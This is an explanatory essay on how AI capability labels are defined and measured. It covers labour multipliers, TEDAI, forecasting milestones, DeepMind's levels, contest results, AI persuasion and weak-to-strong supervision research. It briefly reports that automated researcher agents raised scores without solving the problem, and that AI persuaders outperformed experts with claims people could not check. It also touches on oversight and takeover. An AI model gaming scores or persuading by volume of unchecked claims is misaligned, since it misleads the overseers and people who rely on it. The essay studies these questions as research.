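| 3x AIs | A junior engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, though much faster and more knowledgeable | About 1.6 times |
| 10x AIs | A median engineer at a top AI company | About 3.2 times |
| AI that dominates top human experts | A top human expert | Very unclear, perhaps 15 times |
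| Very generally superhuman AIs | Very hard to predict | Very hard to predict |

The overall figures come from a short calculation. Greenblatt assumed that two fifths of AI progress comes from better software and the rest from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the software part. If m is the labour multiplier and t is the share of the extra speed lost to the shortage of computing power, then:

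overall speed-up = 2/5 × [1 + (m − 1)(1 − t)] + 3/5

With m = 3 and t = 25%, the bracket is 2.5 and the overall speed-up is 1.6. The overall speed-up is 1.8 if nothing is lost and 1.4 if half the extra speed is lost. Greenblatt expected the loss to grow with the multiplier, because the faster people work, the more often they have to wait for computing power. At m = 10, the overall speed-up is 4.6 with no loss and 2.8 if half the extra speed is lost.

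### Ten times faster on most of the work

A similar problem arises within the labour itself, because AI does not speed up every task equally. Suppose a project takes ten days. AI does eight days' worth of the work ten times faster and makes no difference to the other two. The project now takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster rather than ten. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster:

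overall speed-up = 1 / (p/s + 1 − p)

This calculation differs from the one for AI progress because the project's tasks follow one another, so the slow ones add their full time to the total. Greenblatt's formula for AI progress adds together the contributions of software improvements and extra computing power, which occur in parallel.

How much the model speeds up a project depends on the share of the work it can help with. If it could help with only half the work, the project would run 1.8 times faster, and if it could help with 95%, the project would run 6.9 times faster. A company whose staff mostly write code could therefore report a very different speedup from one whose staff mostly negotiate with suppliers, even if both used the same model.

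An effect label can also change without any change in the model, because the speed-up depends partly on how managers organise the work. In the ten-day project, reorganising the project so that the old model could do nine days' worth instead of eight would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 5.3. A better model that did the original eight days' worth a hundred times faster would raise it only to 4.8. Greenblatt's six months of adaptation reduces this problem, but some companies will use the six months better than others.

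Whether the model in the example is a 3x AI or a 10x AI depends on how people spend the two days that it does not shorten. If they spend them waiting for a training run to finish, employees who ran ten times faster would have to wait too, so the model is as useful as those employees and counts as a 10x AI. If they spend them on decisions that the model cannot help with, employees who ran ten times faster would finish those sooner, so the model is only as useful as employees who ran about 3.6 times faster. Total project times are therefore not enough to determine which label applies.

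### AI that dominates top human experts

Labour multipliers become less informative once people contribute little, so Greenblatt added a level for the point at which human cognitive work is obsolete. "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TEDAI, is strictly better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that a person could do remotely. It must also be at least twice as fast as the experts and cost at most five times as much. The experts may use only AI that was available in January 2023, because an expert with access to the AI being tested could pass every question to it, and the test would then compare the AI with itself.

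Greenblatt's cost condition at first required the AI to be half the price of the expert. Greenblatt then noticed that this would be hard to observe if AI could do every job better, because wages should fall and the price of computing power should rise until employers hardly care which they hire. Allowing the AI to be up to five times as expensive avoids that problem. But a commenter pointed out that if people are still five times cheaper at some tasks, employers have a reason to keep hiring them, so human labour is not obsolete.

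The same commenter thought the definition fitted badly with the description of TEDAI as seeming about as smart as a top expert. AI's abilities are uneven, so by the time a system meets the conditions on its worst task, it should be far beyond any expert on most of the others. The word "virtually" leaves open how many tasks a system may be weak at.

Another objection was that a few jobs requiring very specific experience could delay TEDAI until long after AI had overtaken people at everything important. For example, an engineer who has run one particular chip-making process for years knows things about it that no AI has had a chance to learn. An AI might be able to take over the job after a month of instruction and still fail the definition today. Greenblatt accepted the objection and admitted that the published definition underspecified this point. Greenblatt now takes the label to mean that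 an employer would strictly prefer the AI to any human expert, setting aside narrow experience specific to the job. That is closer to what most people would want from the label, but it still requires a judgment about which experience is narrow.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

One commenter raised a more basic objection to labour multipliers. Companies train reasoning models partly by having other AI systems generate practice data and grade the answers. The commenter doubted that employees working at double speed could have produced those models without that help. If they could not, some fairly ordinary model of the time may already have helped more than doubling the labour would have, which readers would not have guessed from the description of a 3x AI.

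Greenblatt replied that the multiplier covers only work that employees would otherwise do or would typically do, and conceded that this makes the definition less precise. An alternative was to count only research engineering, where a trial could compare engineers with and without the AI. The commenter then pointed out that the multiplier could now understate an AI's effect. An AI that was mediocre at engineers' usual tasks but superb at mass-producing new training exercises might set off very rapid progress while scoring below 2x. One suggested repair was to let a system also qualify if overall AI progress had become more than 1.5 times faster for any reason. That would cover this dangerous case, but it would make the definition depend again on computing power, which the labour measure was supposed to avoid.

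In retrospect, Greenblatt would also have included a level for AI that can fully automate AI R&D, which probably comes before TEDAI because AI research does not require, for example, excellent vision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls this level "Superhuman AI Researcher" and defines its milestones by whether a company would rather give up human workers or AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

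An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to average a profile of skills, because the choice takes all of them into account. But it can mislead. Suppose engineers alone could produce 40 units of work, AI alone 60, and the two together 200. The company would fire the engineers if it had to choose, so the AI is an Automated Coder, even though losing the engineers would cut output from 200 units to 60.

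### How much faster one laboratory is going

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that November that AI had already made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%. They all now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they put the chance of "TED-AI" before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They briefly describe TED-AI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, leaving out the conditions on speed and cost.

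The 1.7 figure comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. AI's contribution is then a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, if the causes multiply, and 1.8 if they add. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which gives roughly 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution if the causes multiply and the 80% is held fixed.

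The doubling is based largely on test scores. On Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. METR suggested that, to explain the lower figure, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

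METR was confident that Anthropic had not begun to increase its training compute more quickly, which rules out one obvious alternative explanation. The share due to AI is still a judgement, and METR called it substantially uncertain. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind on which the agents in the previous section did best. If models were improving more slowly at choosing research projects, the index might not reflect it.

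Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the report was "missing too much". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was not surprised by METR's findings, but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

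Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model gave a much larger number, reporting that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR collected these figures through interviews and informal Slack polls. In May 2026, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Lifland and colleagues, who used self-reported gains in one of their simpler forecasts, also warned that these reports may be too optimistic.

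The two figures put the same models at different levels on Greenblatt's scale. An overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a labour multiplier of about 3.3 if a quarter of the extra speed is lost to the shortage of computing power, so the models would be 3x AIs. Taken at face value, the employees' answers would make them 10x AIs. Even with half the extra speed lost, a multiplier of 12 should make overall progress 3.2 times faster, which is above the top of METR's range. Employees may be overestimating their gains, or they may be much faster at their own tasks while something else holds back the company's overall progress. Neither figure strictly fits the scale, because the scale measures gains relative to the tools of January 2023. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had better AI than in January 2023.

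## "Superhuman" and levels defined by percentile

The best-known alternative to labour multipliers ranks AI against people. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sorts AI systems by performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does that well).

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems (one task or a clearly scoped set) | General systems (a wide range of non-physical tasks), as of 2023 |
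|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculator software | People doing small jobs online |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
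| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein shapes) | None; this would be "artificial superintelligence" |

"Skilled adults" are adults who already have the relevant skill. A model's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This defines the reference group more clearly than "human-level" does, though Morris and colleagues did not always use that group. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but most people cannot draw well, and "Expert" requires a system to match the top tenth of those who can.

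A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 the leading chatbots were "Competent" at short essays and simple code but only "Emerging" at most other things, including mathematics, so their overall rating was "Emerging". An "Exceptional" general system would be in the top 1% on most tasks, which no person is. If two skills were unrelated, only one in 10,000 of the people who have both would be in the top 1% at each. The names of the higher levels can therefore mislead, since "Exceptional AGI" suggests a gifted individual when the system would be closer to a large staff of specialists.

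### What it would take to place a model

To find a model's percentile on a single task, testers would have to give the task to adults with the skill under the same conditions and compare their scores with the model's. A few dozen people are enough for a rough estimate of the median. Estimating the 99th percentile takes far more, because a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%. With 300 people, the chance falls to about 5%. No sample can establish that a model outperforms 100% of humans, since the best person may not be in it.

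There is no agreed test for general systems. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count, what share a system must pass, whether some tasks (such as learning a new skill) are compulsory, and whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. They expected the required share to be very high but short of 100%. A model that reaches the 99th percentile on 75 of 100 tasks would be "Exceptional" if "most tasks" means more than half, but not if the required share is 90%.

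"Levels of AGI" proposes no benchmark, and argues that a good one would have to keep adding tasks because nobody can list everything a general system might do. Showing that a model has not reached a level is easier, since it only requires finding some tasks that people can typically do and the model cannot.

### A research agenda with a stated range

Even without a test, the grid lets researchers say roughly which systems they have in mind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, used it to set the range of Google DeepMind's safety research. They considered "Exceptional AGI", Level 4. They chose a level mainly to have something concrete to discuss, because different harms depend on different capabilities and no single level marks the start of all of them. (The company's rules for its own models use separate thresholds, called critical capability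 levels.)

The agenda rests on five assumptions:

- Developers will keep building frontier AI by the current approach, which relies on learning and search with growing amounts of computing power and data.
- Progress will not stop when AI matches the most capable people.
- Nobody knows when Exceptional AGI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI that automates research could speed up its own development.
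- Capabilities will grow roughly continuously as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort.

The last assumption matters most for the range. If there are no large jumps, researchers can prepare for the capabilities that the next few increases in scale are likely to bring, and leave stronger systems for later. Shah and colleagues can tolerate sudden improvements that are rare, not too large, and confined to narrow skills. They cite work that predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is some evidence against huge jumps, but an error of 20 points could easily hide an important change. They also acknowledge that someone outside the company might suddenly make a released model more capable by discovering a better way to prompt it.

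Continuity here is relative to inputs rather than calendar time. Progress could become ten times faster without breaking the assumption if research effort, much of it by AI, grew to match. Safety work would then have to speed up too, and Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do most of it.

The range extends past Level 4 to include superhuman abilities that people cannot easily understand unaided. The agenda proposes to handle these with "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people judge AI. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Shah and colleagues think this could work for a system with "moderately stronger capabilities" than its overseer, even if it would fail with superintelligence. It is unclear how much stronger "moderately stronger" is.

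The 2025 agenda and the grid also define "superintelligence" differently. On the grid, a general system slightly better than every person is already an artificial superintelligence. The agenda uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's far higher standard of human-like general intelligence taken to an unimaginable degree. A system that narrowly beat the best people at everything would be superintelligent on the grid, but might still fall within the agenda's range.

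The plan for systems beyond the range is for aligned AI to help align its successors. This requires the earlier models to actually be aligned, because monitoring might stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm but would not make it try its best at research that people struggle to check.

Shah and colleagues also set aside "goal drift", in which a model learns so much while running that its concepts change, and its goals with them. One of their reasons was that AI lagged far behind people at learning new skills on the spot. GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 considerably weakens that reason. The score does not show that Astra's goals drift, but Shah and colleagues had recommended monitoring this ability for signs that the risk was becoming more plausible. Because they published their reasoning, readers can see that the exclusion should be reconsidered.

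### Better than whom, and at what

In the grid, "superhuman" applies only to systems that beat every individual. Other writers use the word for a system that beats the average person, all people working together, or an organisation such as a company. Each comparison can apply to one task, most tasks or all tasks, so the word has at least twelve readings. They range from beating the average person at one task, which a pocket calculator does, to beating all people working together at every task.

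Even in chess, outperforming the best individual can mean either beating the best player in one match or reliably beating all players. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Shah and colleagues call its performance superhuman, but the grid puts it one level lower, at "Exceptional". Modern programs easily meet the stricter standard. In 2024 the top chess program had a rating of 3643, compared with a human record of 2882. The difference implies that the program would take about 98.8% of the points in a match against a player with that record rating.

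Comparing a model with groups of people raises another problem, because a developer can run many copies of the model. One copy might beat every individual accountant and still do worse than an accounting firm, whose staff divide the work and remember a client for years. Many copies working together might outperform the firm. Whether the system is superhuman then depends on whether the label describes one copy or all of them.

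None of these readings directly measures how dangerous a system is, either. In a forum discussion of the phrase "overwhelmingly superintelligent", one participant objected that whether AI could overwhelm humanity depends on society's defences as well as on the AI's intelligence. An AI could threaten to take control without being superintelligent. The participant also wanted to separate AI that people cannot control from AI that could *build* something they cannot control, because the two require different precautions.

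### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

Some of the most exact definitions come from "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" by how many agents the leading AI company could run and how fast they would work. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 agents for each of its human research engineers. Each agent would, on average, finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Coding here includes setting up experiments but not coming up with them or choosing which to run.

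Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, add three further milestones and estimate how much each would speed up progress in AI software.

| Milestone | Standard | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The company's best coder, on coding tasks | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher, on the whole job | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | A lead over the best researcher twice as large as the best researcher's lead over the median one | 250 times |
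| Artificial superintelligence | The same kind of lead over the best professional, at every cognitive task | 2,000 times |

The superhuman AI researcher must also meet the conditions on speed and number of copies, so "superhuman" here means much more than outperforming the best person. A company with 100 engineers would gain 3,000 agents, each coding 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Kokotajlo and Lifland still expected research to speed up only fivefold, because of bottlenecks elsewhere in the process.

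Tying the definition to a company makes it concrete, but whether a model meets it can then change with the company's computing power. If 5% of that computing power can run only 2,000 agents, the model is not yet a superhuman coder at that company. If the company increases its computing power by 50%, the same share can run 3,000 agents and the same model qualifies.

The definition of the superintelligent AI researcher contains two phrases that set different thresholds. Suppose the best researcher is worth eight median ones, a lead of three doublings. Under one phrase, the AI's lead over the best researcher must be twice as large, which is six doublings, or 64 times. Under the other, it must be two doublings larger, which is five doublings, or 32 times.

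Lifland and Jurkovic, who had written the definition together, also disagreed about what test result would indicate a superhuman coder. They considered using METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model's success rate falls below a set level. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon needed at 80% reliability was 1.5 months. Lifland's was 10 years, 80 times as long, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

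Some readers also found the names confusing. One critic of the scenario admitted they had probably not kept a consistent idea of how many skills "superhuman coder" and "superhuman AI researcher" covered. By December 2025 the forecasters were using different milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an "Automated Coder" instead, and requires superintelligence to be much better than the best humans at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. The earlier definition required this for every cognitive task.

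### OpenAI's five levels

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was tracking its progress towards "human-level" AI with five internal levels:

1. AI that can hold a conversation.
2. "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. "Agents", which can act on a user's behalf.
4. AI that can come up with innovations.
5. AI that can do the work of an organisation.

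The researcher David Manheim objected that the higher levels describe superintelligence. He argued that Level 2 might already fit the first of Bostrom's three types of superintelligence, minds that are like a human's but faster; that Level 4 could fit the second, minds that are vastly smarter; and that Level 5 fits the third, systems that get superior results by combining many smaller intelligences.

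The objection is strongest at Level 5, since no individual can do the work of a whole organisation. It is weaker at Level 2, because fast answers to basic problems are not the same as a whole human mind running faster. Manheim also acknowledged that OpenAI might mean systems only as capable as human organisations.

He also doubted that these were levels. Many people act independently without being able to reason like someone with a doctorate, and many firms run grocery shops or taxi fleets without employing anyone who has one. AI might therefore reach Level 5 without reaching Level 4, and calling a system "Level 3" would not imply that it had the abilities of Level 2. The DeepMind grid avoids this problem because each level requires more of the same thing. OpenAI has since used the word "superhuman" in its safety policy to describe a research agent in one of the "Critical" thresholds.

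### Full marks and room at the top

Competitions supply what most jobs lack, a shared set of tasks and a ranking of people who are very good at them.

| Contest | AI | Best human result | Human entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2026 | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42, by seven people | 666 contestants under 20 |
| ICPC programming final, 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | University teams |
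| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2026 | 535.4 of 600 | 498.27 | School students |
| AtCoder finals, algorithm division, 2026 | 8,300 points | 4,300 points | 12 of the world's best competitive programmers |

The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, achieved the first perfect AI scores at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. They did better than 98.9% of the contestants and tied with the other seven. The grid requires a superhuman system to outperform everyone, so this result does not qualify. No model could have qualified on this test, because seven contestants got full marks and a model cannot score higher than that.

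The contest was more informative in 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points and five people earned all 42, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). AI was then clearly below the best contestants, but a perfect score in 2026 does not show whether it is now level with them or far above them. The contest also no longer separates the leading models from one another, since an investor gave the 2026 problems to four more models and all four scored 42. The contestants are teenagers, whereas the grid's percentiles refer to skilled adults.

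OpenAI's system, a group of models, beat every human team at the 2025 ICPC final. It had the same five hours as the students and submitted its answers to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly, while an experimental model chose which answers to submit and solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission. GPT-5's 11 correct answers only equalled the best human team's total. Google's Gemini solved 10 problems, which Google DeepMind (2025) said would have put it second among the universities.

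The two 2026 programming results are better evidence of superhuman ability, because the scoring allowed a system to score higher than the best person. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system beat the top contestant at the Informatics Olympiad by 37 points under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions. The developers had built the system specifically for the contest. Elicitation made a large difference in their earlier trials. On the 2025 problems, one of their smaller models scored 291 after training, below the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, and 468 when it could also test and refine many solutions.

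AtCoder has the most suitable reference group for a claim that a system outperforms the best person. An OpenAI system nearly doubled the runner-up's score there, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system solved five problems, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved, so even the finalists' pooled answers would have fallen short. But the finalists were competing against each other and might have solved more as a team.

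All these results concern short problems with answers that a judge can check. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) doubted that people would have a realistic chance of winning such a contest again, but said human programmers were not yet obsolete. Epoch AI's test of real work, published four months later, supports that caveat. There is strong evidence for "superhuman at contest programming", but that is a much narrower claim than "superhuman programmer".

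### Persuasion at machine speed

Persuasion has no world ranking, so researchers had to find strong human competitors themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

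The AI systems moved opinion more than any group of human persuaders did. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

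Averages could hide a few people who are better than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. None of the 318 estimates, which covered 275 people, exceeded the AI's. This supports the claim that the AI was better than the best person tested, in text conversations between strangers. The result does not cover experienced politicians or salespeople, a doctor writing to a patient, or anyone speaking face to face. The paper's title specifies "expert humans" and "text-based dialogue". Hackenburg previewed the work in a talk, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (Hackenburg, 2026), whose subtitle, "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion", omits both limits.

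In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised average donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

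The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Whether AI is a superhuman persuader therefore depends on whether speed counts. "AI 2027" includes speed in its definitions, but the DeepMind grid does not.

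A political campaign has no reason to slow its AI down, so the faster system is the relevant one for that purpose. A developer whose staff review a model's arguments for its own work could require shorter, slower messages, which might remove much of the model's advantage over the reviewers. They would still have to check the claims, because people in the study were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with changing their minds.

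## Weak and strong, trusted and untrusted

Most of the labels so far compare AI with people or with the work people do, whereas "weak" and "strong" compare one model with another. Alignment researchers adopted these two labels because they want to know whether people could supervise AI far more capable than themselves. They cannot test this before such AI exists, but they can easily have a small model supervise a large one.

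This use of "weak" and "strong" comes from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a strong model could learn to outperform the weak model that taught it.

### A small model as the teacher

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times as much computing power behind its pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) as the smallest. For each task the team trained three models:

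1. The weak supervisor is a small model that learns from correct answers. It then labels new examples, and gets some of them wrong.
2. The strong student is a large model that learns only from the supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is the same large model after training on correct answers, which gives an idea of the best the student could do.

The student might simply copy the supervisor's mistakes. But a large model has already picked up much of what it needs in pretraining, so the labels may only have to indicate which task it should do. Burns and colleagues measured the outcome as the share of the performance gap recovered:

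recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A result of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it matches the ceiling.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
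| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the replies themselves, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, which was surprising because their training pushed them to agree with those supervisors. Their results were weakest on reward modeling, the task that matters most for alignment, where they recovered little of the performance lost to weak supervision. Reward models predict what people would prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

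In the chess experiment, each model taught a slightly larger one, from the smallest up to the largest. Every model in the middle was the strong student in one step and the weak supervisor in the next, so "weak" and "strong" are names for roles. The paper also calls some supervisors "GPT-2-level", which describes them by comparison with a model that was not in the experiment.

### How people differ from small models

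Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their set-up may be easier than the real problem. One is that a future model that has read a vast amount of human writing will be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. If people train it on their judgements, it may learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the best answer it has. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small models. The larger the student, the less often it repeated its supervisor's errors, but this encouraging trend might not carry over to human supervisors.

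The second difference is that the models' pretraining text included examples of people doing many of the same tasks well, such as answering simple science questions on a forum. A superhuman model may have abilities that no text demonstrates, and these may be harder to bring out. In one small test with image models, the student clearly outperformed its supervisor even though its pretraining had included no classification labels. That result makes the worry less serious for pictures of everyday objects, but it is little evidence about research that no person can follow.

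Both differences would make the published results too optimistic. The team suggested checking how much they matter by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models.

### Two pairs with the same ratio

Suppose researchers try a method on two pairs of models and score each model out of 100.

| | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
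| First pair | 60 | 75 | 90 | 15 / 30 = 0.5 |
| Second pair | 85 | 90 | 95 | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |

If the test consists of yes-or-no questions, the first supervisor is only a little better than random guessing. The second supervisor scores 10 points higher than the first pair's student, yet both supervisors are called "weak" and both experiments report a ratio of 0.5. A reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell whether anyone has tried the method with a supervisor as good as the second one, or better. Reporting all three scores helps, but they compare the models only on that test. A model that scores 60 on a hard exam may be more capable than one that scores 85 on an easy quiz.

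The ratio also becomes less stable as the gap shrinks. One extra point for the student raises the first ratio from 0.5 to 0.53 and the second from 0.5 to 0.6. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, a student that recovered 1,537.5% of the gap. The paper's other figures imply that the strong ceiling was only about 0.08 points better than the weak supervisor, so a gain of about 1.2 points was enough to produce that percentage. The "strong" model had 8 billion parameters and the "weak" one 1.7 billion, but they were almost equally good at this task. On a different dataset, the same student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

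In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues measured progress towards a perfect score, which avoids this instability because the denominator does not depend on which strong model the researchers picked. By that measure, the first student closes 15/40 of the distance, or 0.38, and the second closes 5/15, or 0.33. Readers still cannot tell from the result where the weak model started.

However wide the gap is, calculating the original ratio also requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. People have no such answers for work they cannot evaluate, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can calculate the ratio for the systems that motivated the research.

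### Whether the results hold for newer models

Later work has replicated the basic effect, but with more qualifications. Le and colleagues trained reward models from the Llama and Qwen families, using students with 8 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the student beat its supervisor on 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and model family, and all three failures were in the Qwen family. The student also beat its supervisor in 22 of 24 tests on datasets neither had been trained on. However, it fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling on those datasets, compared with 1.0 on the original ones. Weak labels account for little of the 6.4-point shortfall, most of which would remain if the student had been trained on correct labels from the original dataset.

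Unfamiliar material can do more damage when the supervisor has to label it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, an October 2025 paper, tested this with images blurred or otherwise corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student performed worse than its supervisor. People supervising a superhuman system would often face work unlike anything they had judged before, so this may be the more relevant result.

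Size alone does not make a model "strong" in the required sense. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo models saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to outperform their supervisors, but later versions of the same models succeeded with the same number of parameters, and the transition was fairly sharp.

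More labels are not always better either. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a student with unlimited data should eventually copy its supervisor perfectly, which would reduce the ratio to 0. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which an intermediate number of labels works best, and cites large experiments on language models where adding labels eventually eliminated the gain.

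Findings also differ on which gaps between weak and strong models are easiest to bridge. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models were closer in size, as when one 7-billion-parameter model taught another. The 2023 chess results showed the same pattern, but on the language questions larger students recovered more. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several modifications, and only the reward for confidence showed possible signs of helping consistently.

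Anthropic's automated researchers reached a ratio close to 1 with two models that were a substantial distance apart. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of preferences between chatbot replies. The best of these methods recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

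The score of 0.97 may overstate how close the problem is to being solved, because the models were small. The weak one had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, which kept each training run under two hours. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. A third method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, improved the score by only half a point when the team adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, and that gain could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's judgements properly, so the failure may be fixable. They also caught the agents raising scores in ways that did not solve the problem, and recommend testing any method the agents find on entirely new data.

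None of these students was close in capability to the strongest models of late 2026. Chen and colleagues used a more capable student, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and had Claude Sonnet 5 create its training data, but the two models differed only slightly in capability. The evidence therefore covers wide gaps between small models and a narrow gap between large ones. The most important case, a wide gap with a highly capable stronger model, is still largely untested.

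### Judges of different strengths

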